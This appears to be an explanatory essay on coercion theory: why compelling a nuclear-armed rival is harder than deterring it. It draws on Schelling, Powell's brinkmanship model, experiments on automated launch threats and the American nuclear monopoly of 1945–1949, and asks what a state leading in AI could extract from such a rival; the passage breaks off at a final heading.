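# Compellence and deterrence against a nuclear-armed state, and what an AI leader could demand

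## Deterrence, compellence and the survivable arsenal

Coercion, in international politics, means using threats to get a state to choose what one wants. Its two forms are deterrence, which aims to keep a state from starting something, such as an invasion, and compellence, which aims to make it do something, stop doing something or undo something it has done. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and much of the later literature builds on his distinction.

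Scholars generally regard compellence as harder than deterrence, and there is reason to think it is harder still when the target (the state that receives the demand) can answer with nuclear weapons. The distinction dates from the 1960s, but it now bears on how much a state that pulled far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could make a nuclear-armed rival give up.

### Taking a thing and making someone hand it over

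A state uses brute force when it takes what it wants, and coercion when it makes someone else hand it over. The two can look identical from outside. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, gives the example of the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. Mueller (2007), in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, gives a clearer modern example. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to destroy it, and presumably did not expect Baghdad to lose interest in nuclear weapons. The attack was brute force because its success did not depend on any decision by Iraq.

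Coercion always leaves the target a choice, which the coercer tries to influence by threatening pain. Brute force depends on relative strength, and opposing strengths can cancel out, but two states can still hurt each other terribly. As Schelling remarks, nobody believed that the Russians could take Chicago, but everyone accepted that they might destroy it. A state that would lose every conventional battle may therefore still be able to do its opponent intolerable harm.

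Brute force also cannot obtain anything that requires the target's cooperation, however unwilling. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but getting him to walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he starts moving. An order to withdraw, a set of documents and the dismantling of a weapons programme that only the target's own engineers understand all require this kind of cooperation.

For a coercive threat to work, the target must expect to lose less by complying than by refusing. It must also believe that the threatened harm will stop, or never come, if it complies. Strategists call this belief assurance, and without it the threat gives the target no reason to comply.

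### The two drivers

*The Art of Commitment* (Schelling, 1966) illustrates the difference between deterring and compelling with a driver who parks his car across another's path. The first driver then has nothing more to do, and if there is a collision, the other driver will have chosen it.

Now suppose the other driver wants the road cleared and threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves. He is in a much worse position, because he can still brake and the man in the parked car knows it. To make the threat work, he has to drive so fast that he can no longer stop in time. Only the parked driver can then prevent the crash, and he has what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, calls the "last clear chance". Even this may fail, because a car may take longer to start than to stop. In that case the parked driver could not get out of the way once the threat became believable.

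The first difference between deterrence and compellence is who has to act. A state that deters lays a minefield or stations a garrison, then waits. Its opponent would have to take the provocative step, which is the one the state has forbidden. A compeller, the state making the demand, has to take the provocative step itself.

Deterrence and compellence also differ in timing. A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, the mines explode" remains in force for as long as the mines are in working order, and the side that laid them would be happy never to have them tested. A demand to leave needs a deadline, because a target with unlimited time can always claim to be about to leave. The deadline is hard to choose because it must give the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can avoid complying.

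A deterrer punishes the target only if it acts, whereas a compeller usually has to start punishing the target and continue until it does what the compeller demands. Threatening to punish the target if it doesn't comply is a poor substitute, because often the only way to become committed to an action is to begin it. The compeller must therefore choose a punishment that it can bear for as long as the target holds out. A deterrer can threaten a response out of all proportion to what it is protecting, because if the threat works, it never has to carry it out.

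If a man threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves, nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. In a footnote, Schelling describes a film pirate who puts a knife to his captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The mate laughs, since the captive can't tell them anything with his throat cut. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the same difficulty. They are naturally suited to threatening punishment if an adversary acts, but very badly suited to inflicting punishment until it complies.

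Milder instruments suit compellence better. Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for soldiers and officials, cites President Eisenhower's use of economic and diplomatic threats in 1956 to make Britain, France and Israel stop their military operations against Egypt. A government can keep up such pressure for a while and lift it when the target gives way.

Finally, yielding to compellence is more visible than yielding to deterrence. A deterred state simply continues not to act, and it can give any reason it likes. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island its Nationalist enemies held just off the mainland. The Soviet Union could maintain that it had never meant to attack Western Europe, and no one could be sure this was false. A state that withdraws its troops or dismantles its missiles after a public demand cannot explain away its compliance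 like this.

Schelling's example is the American naval base at Guantanamo. If the Americans had left when Fidel Castro turned off its water, everyone would have seen it as a surrender. If an earthquake had cut the supply and bringing water in by tanker had proved uneconomical, they could have left with dignity. A threat makes compliance more damaging, and in a bad case it adds more to the harm of giving in than to the harm of holding out. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, used to say of Quemoy that the United States had no vital interest there but could not accept leaving under duress. A compeller can reduce the harm of giving in by making its demand privately or leaving it a little vague, though a vague demand is harder to obey.

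Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies of compellence and put its success rate at about 35 percent. The exact figure should not be given much weight, and it is hard to compare with a rate for deterrence, because successful deterrence often leaves no event to count. As Mueller notes, a state also sometimes "deters" an attack that its adversary had little inclination to launch. Still, if compellence fails about two times in three, a state needs a good reason to rely on it in a nuclear crisis.

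### Where the line blurs

A threat meant to halt an invader can be described as compelling him to stop or as deterring him from advancing further. Mueller thinks the choice between these descriptions is purely semantic. He prefers to treat deterrence and compellence as two ends of a continuum, and holds that they are far more alike than different. He agrees that compellence tends to be harder, other things being equal, partly because states are inclined to keep the policies they have. The game theorist Robert Powell likewise calls the distinction conceptually elusive.

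Schelling acknowledges in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat meant to stop something already under way, such as overflights or the occupation of an island, has some of the character of compellence. The threatening side may have to move first, and it must again specify when the other side has to comply. It may not need to specify how much, because a demand to stop flying over a country is clear enough. Once a war has begun, the distinction between deterrence and compellence may disappear. In Korea, American forces were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South.

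A state making a demand can also exploit the blurred line between compellence and deterrence. Ships that blockade a port serve a demand, but once in position they can wait, like the parked car, and leave the other side to decide whether to run the blockade. Or the driver who wants the road cleared can creep forward and nudge the parked car's bumper. This is less convincing than approaching at speed, but it is also much less dangerous, and if the parked driver stays put, the one who nudged him can pretend it was an accident.

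The distinction is still useful, but sorting real demands into two groups requires a rule. A workable one is that a demand is compellent if it requires the target to give up something it now holds or stop something it is now doing, and deterrent if the target can satisfy it by carrying on as before. Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank, draws nearly the same line, saying that deterrence seeks to maintain the status quo and compellence to change it.

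By this rule, an order to halt an invasion is compellent because the invader is advancing when he receives it. It is a mild case, since he keeps the ground he has taken; an order to withdraw would be a much larger demand. A demand to pay tribute or admit inspectors is also compellent, even though it requires a new action, because the target would give up money or secrecy it now has.

Whether a demand is deterrent or compellent depends on who holds the thing in dispute, not on who has a right to it. A government that demands the return of stolen territory is compelling the thief, even if its claim is just. Possession matters because the difficulty of a demand depends heavily on what the target would have to give up, and states tend to fight harder for what they have than for what they would merely like. A demand can also change from deterrent to compellent overnight. "Do not occupy that hill"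 is a deterrent demand on Monday, but if the other side's troops climb the hill that night, demanding on Tuesday that they leave is compellent. The interests at stake are the same, but the side that wants the hill empty now has to make the next move.

### Second strike

When the target has nuclear weapons, much depends on whether they would survive an attack. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. An arsenal is survivable if enough of it would outlast any first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. President Kennedy made this the standard for American forces in his 1961 budget message, which said an aggressor must see that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike" and get through the aggressor's defences (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964).

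The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to whether it meets that standard. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He answered that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance that one of them would survive the attack directed at it was about one in a million.

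Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force must meet six requirements, of which surviving the attack was only one. It must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Nuclear states have since worked hard to clear these hurdles. They keep missiles in hardened silos, move them around on trucks and hide them in submarines. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the United States and Russia held about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads in January 2026. China had some 620, up from around 600 a year earlier. China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, but it may have begun to deploy a few with operational forces, and it is developing an early-warning system. To Kristensen and Korda, the aim appears to be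 a stronger second strike.

### What the AI leader can and cannot do

Suppose one state, the AI leader, is ahead of a nuclear-armed rival in artificial intelligence. It is richer than the rival and has stronger conventional and cyber capabilities, but it cannot be confident of disarming the rival. What the leader could demand depends on this last assumption.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways the AI leader could try to disarm a rival. It could try to destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons were left. Each method would stop retaliation at a different one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. There is little margin for error, because a single submarine may carry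 as many as 200 warheads, and one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

The leader would also have to trust its own tools. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it without doubt. A government that thought such a capability would probably work would still need far more confidence before risking its cities on it.

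The United States and Russia already have a lopsided rivalry of this kind. Winter-Levy says the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but he sees real limits on what the United States can extract from Russia on matters Russia cares about.

The assumption is open to dispute. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, would break the framework that kept the superpowers from war. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could undo mutual deterrence. Lalwani herself allows that a very sudden jump in AI capability could change the calculation. These doubts may be justified, but a leader that could reliably destroy its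 rival's arsenal could use brute force and would have much less need to persuade the rival of anything. As long as it cannot, it must use threats to get what it wants from the rival's government, and the rival can threaten it back.

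## Why a nuclear-armed target resists: stakes, risk and loss

If two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the war would destroy it too. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) explains how such states can still coerce each other. A state can do things that make an unintended nuclear war more likely, such as fighting a limited war, and carry on until its opponent finds the danger too great and gives way.

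Strategists call this brinkmanship, and Schelling worked out its logic. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells one of his examples, in which two mountain climbers are on the same rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he asks, the threat is hard to believe, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge or take one foot off the mountain. This makes an accident much more likely, and his partner may give in to avoid it.

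A state that is very reluctant to raise the risk may still engage in brinkmanship because, as Powell points out, it may be even more reluctant to back down.

### Bidding with risk

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the states bid with risk. Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, a nuclear crisis exposes both sides to the danger, whoever wins. The danger stops growing when the less determined side quits. If one state would accept a 5 percent chance of disaster and the other quits at 2 percent, both have run a 2 percent risk.

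In Powell's model, a state that knew its opponent was willing to run more risk would give way at once, so crises happen only when the two sides are unsure which is more determined. As a crisis continues, each side learns that the other is more determined than it had thought, until one decides that holding out is no longer worth the risk.

Powell calls this determination resolve, and defines it as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run in order to prevail. It depends on what the state gains by prevailing (w), what it loses by submitting (s) and what it loses if events get out of control (d). A state that holds out at risk r can expect w(1 − r) − dr, whereas backing down gives it −s. Holding out makes sense as long as w(1 − r) − dr is at least −s, which puts the state's limit at

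R = (w + s) / (w + d)

A target that prevails merely keeps what it already has, so for the target w is zero. A compeller that quietly drops its demand is no worse off than before, so for the compeller s is zero. The formula then gives a simple rule for each side:

- The target resists while the risk of war is below (loss from conceding) / (loss from war).
- The compeller presses while the risk of war is below gain / (gain + loss from war).

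Suppose the target holds something worth 10 to each side, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The target will accept a risk of war of up to 10/1,000, or 1.0 percent, to keep it, and the compeller will accept up to 10/1,010, or 0.99 percent, to get it. Possession alone therefore gives the target almost no advantage. But if the target counts giving it up as a loss of 50, its limit rises to 5 percent. The compeller's limit is still 0.99 percent, so if it knows the target's limit, it should never start the crisis.

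A state would run risks up to these limits only if it were certain that its opponent would then give way, and no state is certain of that in a real crisis. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would make victory only somewhat more likely.

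### What the target stands to lose

The target often has more at stake than the compeller. Powell expects that small nuclear states will generally be able to deter the United States from trying to overthrow their governments. A government facing removal has almost everything to lose, while most regional disputes are not vital to the United States. The target's arsenal can also be far smaller than the compeller's and still deter it. Powell cites a calculation by the physicist Steve Fetter that one 20-kiloton bomb on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. Few regional disputes are worth that many casualties to an American president.

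The target must also consider what the compeller will ask for next. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines a state that orders its opponent to move back a mile and promises not to try again for a second mile. Such a promise is hard to make believable in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word. The compeller can prove its good faith only after the target has given way, whereas a deterrer proves it every day that it does not shoot. Even if the compeller sincerely wants nothing more, a target in the example that expects four more demands of the same size should count its loss as 50, and its limit is 5 percent.

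Making a demand in public raises the stakes for both sides. Suppose the compeller would lose 10 in reputation by dropping the demand. Its limit doubles to 20/1,010, or 1.98 percent. But if the target would also lose an extra 10 by submitting in public, its limit doubles to 2.0 percent. The compeller has gained almost nothing, and the crisis is more dangerous because each side will hold out longer.

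*The Art of Commitment* argues that coercing a government is different from coercing a person, because the people in charge may have everything to lose by yielding even if their country does not. A leader who expects his colleagues to overthrow him for conceding will weigh the loss of his own office. Schelling thought that Japan surrendered in 1945 as much because power shifted within its government as because individuals changed their minds. A threat may therefore have to strengthen the faction that wants to comply, and frightening the leader may not help.

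### Why superior forces do not settle the matter

Powell's formula has no term for the number of tanks or warheads on each side. Military superiority can help the compeller only by changing one of the quantities in the formula. For example, it could lower the target's limit by making war even worse for the target. But if war would already destroy the target's cities, superiority can make it only a little worse. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser likewise reject the idea that having more nuclear weapons than an opponent matters when both sides have large, survivable forces.

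A compeller could also try to reduce its own losses in a war. If missile defences cut its expected loss from 1,000 to 500, its limit rises to 10/510, or 1.96 percent, which is above the target's 1.0 percent. Powell found that defences would make a weaker nuclear state more likely to back down, but only modestly so unless the defences were very good. He also found that, unless they were extremely effective, they would probably increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, even if American leaders knew exactly how well they worked. The reason is that a state with some protection presses its demands harder.

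Powell later came to think that theories of brinkmanship had neglected military strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he argues that they left it out largely by assumption, although leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. He had described this trade-off in a 2012 Saltzman Institute lecture, *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*. Using more force makes a state more likely to prevail if events stay under control, but it also makes events more likely to get out of control.

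In his revised model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A strong army is therefore useful to a compeller, but the compeller has reason to hold much of it back in the disputes that matter most to the target. This fits a common pattern in which a great power makes a demand of a weaker nuclear state but does not use its forces, even though they could win any local battle.

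### Losses and gains

So far the calculation has treated a loss of 10 and a gain of 10 as equally important. But most people would be more upset to lose $100 than pleased to find it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. They called this loss aversion, part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options.

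Loss aversion leaves the target's limit at 1.0 percent (22.5/2,250), because conceding and war are both losses and the extra weight cancels out. The compeller weighs a gain of 10 against a loss that now feels like 2,250, so its limit falls to 0.44 percent (10/2,260). With the same thing at stake, the target will accept more than twice as much risk as the compeller.

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Gary Schaub have used loss aversion to explain why compellence is harder than deterrence. A state that obeys a deterrent threat forgoes something it hoped to gain, while one that obeys a compellent threat gives up something it already has.

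This explanation depends on what each side regards as the status quo. Suppose the compeller demands the return of a province that its neighbour seized last month. If the compeller still thinks of the province as its own, failing to recover it is a loss, and the compeller's limit goes back up to 1.0 percent. If the neighbour is not yet used to owning the province, keeping it feels like a gain, and the neighbour's limit is 0.44 percent. Loss aversion then favours the compeller, although its demand is still compellent. The advantage should move back to the neighbour as it gets used to the new border, so a state that wants something returned has reason to demand it soon.

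In prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight. This is one reason they buy insurance, accepting a small, certain loss to avoid an unlikely disaster. A target makes a similar choice when it concedes to avoid a small risk of nuclear war. If both sides treat every small risk as three times its real size, the target's limit falls to about 0.33 percent and the compeller's to about 0.15 percent. The target still has the higher limit, but it now gives way at a third of the risk it would otherwise have accepted.

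Very large losses have the opposite effect. People tend to feel that a loss a hundred times larger is less than a hundred times worse. If nuclear war feels only 50 times worse than conceding, the target's limit doubles to 2 percent. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger in a crisis, especially because Tversky and Kahneman's estimate comes from people choosing between gambles for money. Loss aversion probably helps the target when both sides agree about who has what. But it only roughly doubles the target's relative resolve, and a large difference in what the two sides stand to lose can easily outweigh it.

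### Resisting because of the threat

People also resist threats because they dislike being pushed around. Psychologists call this reactance, and the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman have applied the idea to coercion between states. If they are right, a threat makes conceding harder even when nobody else learns about it, so reactance is a separate obstacle from the damage that a public surrender does to a state's reputation.

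The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The American leaders who refused to leave Quemoy under duress may have resented China's pressure or feared what China would try next if they gave way. Schelling thought almost everyone in America would have been relieved to see the island sink into the sea, and either motive would explain why the leaders risked a war over it.

Schwartz and Horowitz found some experimental evidence of a backlash. They asked members of the British public to imagine a crisis in which Russia threatened NATO. Those who read about a threat of automatic nuclear launch wanted more military spending and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament than those who read about a vague threat. This suggests that a threat can damage the compeller's longer-term interests even if the target gives way. It does not show that respondents were reacting against being pushed, since a frightened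 person might sensibly want stronger armed forces.

Emotion makes any precise limit doubtful. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that human emotions can bring chance into a crisis in ways that calculations of cost and benefit would not predict. A leader who is angry or humiliated may hold out well past the limit the formula gives, and one who panics may give up well before it, so a compeller that has estimated the target's limit correctly could still end up in a war.

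### What the success rates can show

Downes and Glaser cite Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's 1984 work on deterrence and Todd Sechser's 2011 work on compellence for the finding that compellence is harder than deterrence. The general finding is plausible, but the difference between the two success rates is hard to learn much from because states choose which disputes to enter.

Counting only threats can understate how often targets give way. If targets concede twenty of forty demands before anyone threatens them, and seven of the other twenty after a threat, the measured success rate is 35 percent, although targets gave way in 27 of the forty cases. But compellers hold back demands that they expect targets to refuse, which makes the measured rate higher than it would be if they made every demand.

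Counts of deterrence miss successes too, and nobody knows whether they miss more than counts of compellence do. The difference between the two measured success rates could therefore be larger or smaller than the real difference in difficulty.

Downes and Glaser think that selection also changes which targets remain in a crisis. A target that cares little about the dispute, or is much too weak, will usually concede early. Those that keep refusing tend to roughly match the compeller in commitment and capability combined. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis, so nobody can predict it from the balance of forces or the interests visible at the start.

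A target that is still refusing has therefore probably already accounted for the compeller's superior strength, so reminding it of that strength tells it nothing new. The compeller would do better to show that it cares more about the dispute than the target had believed. This is difficult if the compeller doesn't actually care that much.

Downes and Glaser make an exception for surprise threats. If the target did not expect a nuclear threat when it decided to stand firm, it has to reconsider, and a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage may then help the compeller. This exception is of limited use against a target with a survivable arsenal, because the compeller's advantage will not be large.

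### Committing oneself to act

Even a compeller with the greater resolve has to convince the target that it will act, because it can still back down. Sometimes it can apply pressure that continues without any further decision. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army could not do without them, and the threat worked. Truman did not have to launch an attack that French troops could resist by force. A nuclear-armed rival that supplies itself is much harder to pressure in this way.

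Leaders can also try to limit their own freedom to back down. They can make a threat in public, so that abandoning it would hurt them politically, or give military commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz studied the more extreme option of giving that authority to a machine. A computer will not take into account that a nuclear launch would be suicidal unless somebody has programmed it to.

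The Soviet Union came close to fully automatic nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

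Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public to test how people would respond to automated nuclear threats. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to give Estonia certain kinds of military help. Some participants read a vague warning, while others read an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, either on human orders or through an automated system.

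Participants thought Russia was more likely to carry out the explicit threats than the vague ones, and they were more willing to give in to the explicit ones. All three samples provided at least some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

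It is unclear how much of this applies to compellence. The imaginary Russia was trying to conquer a country, but its threat was deterrent because NATO could comply by doing nothing. A machine can plausibly be set to respond if foreign troops enter Estonia. To compel a withdrawal, it would have to launch at a deadline unless the troops had left, and something would have to judge whether enough of them had gone. If the machine's owner could switch it off, the target might wait for him to do so. If he could not, he could not guarantee the safety of a target that complied a day late or whose compliance the machine failed to detect.

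Schwartz and Horowitz write that their finding "does not at all suggest that states should adopt" automated launch systems, which could make nuclear use more likely. They advise governments to prepare for adversaries who may be tempted to build such systems.

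## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It wanted several things from the Soviet Union, its main rival, but got very little. Whether a lead over a nuclear-armed rival would be worth even less depends on why the monopoly achieved so little.

### London, September 1945

A month after the bombing of Nagasaki, the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to draft peace treaties with the countries that had fought on Germany's side. Pro-Soviet governments had taken power in Romania and Bulgaria, and James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, wanted broader and more democratic ones. He and his British colleague refused to discuss a treaty with either country until it had such a government. This was a compellent demand, because Soviet troops already occupied both countries.

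Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had noted in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb in his pocket at the conference. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, seems to have guessed this. At one tense moment, according to a Department of Energy history, he asked whether Byrnes had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". Byrnes reportedly joked that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that he would use his if Molotov did not stop stalling. That was about as close as American diplomats came to a nuclear threat that autumn.

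Joseph Stalin was on holiday on the Black Sea, so he sent Molotov his instructions by cable. Pechatnov (1999) used these cables to reconstruct Soviet policy in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*. He concludes that the Kremlin knew the bomb gave the Americans a new means of pressure, and that Stalin thought extra toughness was the best way to devalue it. This is Pechatnov's reading of Stalin's motives, as the cables he quotes from the conference are about Romania, Japan and procedure, not the bomb.

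The messages between Stalin and Molotov show that Stalin could accept a failed conference. On September 12 he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania and, if the Allies persisted, to hold up the peace treaty with Italy. If the Allies then signed with Italy on their own, the Soviet Union would have a precedent for making its own treaties with its satellites. On September 27 he wrote that Molotov should show "absolute adamancy" even if the Americans made some concessions, and that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. Molotov replied the next day that he too preferred failure to large concessions, but he still wanted a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan.

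Byrnes had also offered a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years, which might have reassured the Soviet Union after the German invasion. Molotov was interested, but Stalin thought the offer was a trick to give the United States a lasting say in Europe and undercut Soviet alliances.

Stalin, who did not yet have the bomb, made compellent demands too. He wanted a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in Libya, and a share in the control of occupied Japan. Britain and the United States refused both. Neither side in London could get the other to give up territory it already controlled, so the American bomb may not be needed to explain the Soviet refusal over Romania.

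At their next meeting, in Moscow that December, Byrnes agreed to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments if they added a few opposition politicians. The Communists stayed in control of both.

### The Baruch Plan

The Moscow meeting also agreed on a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. Time's *Safety in a Package* reported that it would proceed in four stages, starting with the exchange of scientific information and ending with inspections. Each stage had to succeed before the next could begin. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) record Byrnes accepting a Soviet request that the commission report to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

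In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect countries for secret work. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

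The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

The plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy and its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and factories were, which would also have helped American bombers target them. Stalin had little reason to accept such terms on trust. After Hiroshima, he had told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, to ask for whatever he liked, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the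 Bomb*.

Stalin also faced no immediate penalty for refusing the plan, because Washington had not said how it would respond. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes American policy in the months after the plan failed as "watchful waiting".

### Iran and the ultimatum that nobody can find

Iran looks like the exception. Soviet and British troops had occupied it during the war, under a treaty that required them to leave by March 2, 1946. The Soviet troops stayed on and protected a separatist government in the northern province of Azerbaijan. On March 24 Moscow announced that they would withdraw, and by May they had gone.

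President Truman later took credit for the Soviet withdrawal. In 1952 he told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum with a deadline. Within two hours a White House spokesman explained that Truman had meant an ordinary diplomatic note, which expressed "the earnest hope" that the troops would leave. Truman nevertheless repeated the claim in his memoirs, and in 1957 he added that he had let Stalin know American forces were preparing to move. In 1980, after Truman's death, Senator Henry Jackson said Truman had told him of threatening Gromyko that the United States would drop the bomb if the troops did not leave within 48 hours. Time's *Good Old Days* reported Jackson's claim that the Soviets "moved in 24 hours".

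Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, checked these claims against the record. George Kennan, who was running the American embassy in Moscow that March, remembered no such message. State Department historians searched their own files and the Defense Department's and found no record of one. Thorpe suggests that Truman may have remembered putting three divisions in Austria on alert and wrongly believed he had told Stalin about it.

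Stalin explained the Soviet withdrawal from Iran in a letter of May 8, 1946, to Ja'far Pishevari, the leader of the Azerbaijani separatists (Stalin 1946, *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari*). He wrote that keeping Soviet troops in Iran gave the British and Americans an excuse to keep their own in countries such as Egypt and China. He did not mention the bomb, but he was writing to a client he had just abandoned and was unlikely to admit that he had been frightened.

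Other pressures are easier to document. The treaty deadline had passed, Iran had complained to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union was bargaining with Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, over oil. The historian Jamil Hasanli, who worked in the Baku archives, links the decision to withdraw to the course of those talks. In April Qavam agreed to a joint oil company, subject to his parliament's approval, which let the Soviet Union withdraw its troops with a provisional gain. The parliament rejected the agreement the following year.

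American pressure may well have helped, and Stalin must have been aware that only the United States had the bomb. But Washington was asking him to keep a promise he had already made, about a country that mattered much less to him than Romania or Poland. Since nobody had made a nuclear threat, he could comply without seeming to give in to one.

### Did the bomb shape American diplomacy?

In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that the bomb influenced American policy even before it was ready. In his account, Truman delayed the Potsdam conference of July 1945 so that he could negotiate with the bomb as leverage, and used it on Japan largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, especially in Eastern Europe.

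There is good evidence that the bomb raised American hopes. Stimson's diary for July 22, 1945 records Winston Churchill's remark that Truman had "generally bossed the whole meeting" after reading about the first test. Churchill was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Byrnes also wanted to keep the advantage. In State Department (1945) minutes from October, he describes begging Stimson before the London conference not to recommend to the president that there be international talks on atomic energy.

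Alperovitz's critics reply that this does not explain the bombing of Japan. The historian Barton Bernstein accepted that American leaders hoped for a diplomatic benefit, but he thought they would have dropped the bomb anyway to end the war. The quarrel over Eastern Europe also began before the first nuclear test. Truman had berated Molotov about Poland three months earlier, in April 1945.

Bernstein's version seems better supported, but the dispute is mostly about American motives. Even if Alperovitz is right about those motives, Byrnes expected the bomb to help him in London and won no concessions there.

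### How many bombs, and who knew

The United States had far fewer bombs than most people assumed. The official counts below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column gives higher estimates from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. Part of the difference may come from counting at different times of year.

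| Year | Official count | Total yield (megatons) | NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

About a month after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the United States had enough material for one or two bombs, the air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to Nuclear Secrecy (2012), a blog on the history of nuclear weapons.

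Delivering the bombs was difficult too. Each weighed about five tons, and crews stored it in pieces that took trained technicians most of a day to assemble. Until the end of 1948, only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry one, all in a single unit in Roswell, New Mexico. In January 1949, Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his whole force on a practice raid against Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed.

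Very few people in Washington knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and "a few others" knew. Truman received no formal count until April 1947, when the commission reported that it probably had the parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. The London conference, the Iran crisis and the Baruch Plan had all ended by then.

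### Why the monopoly bought so little

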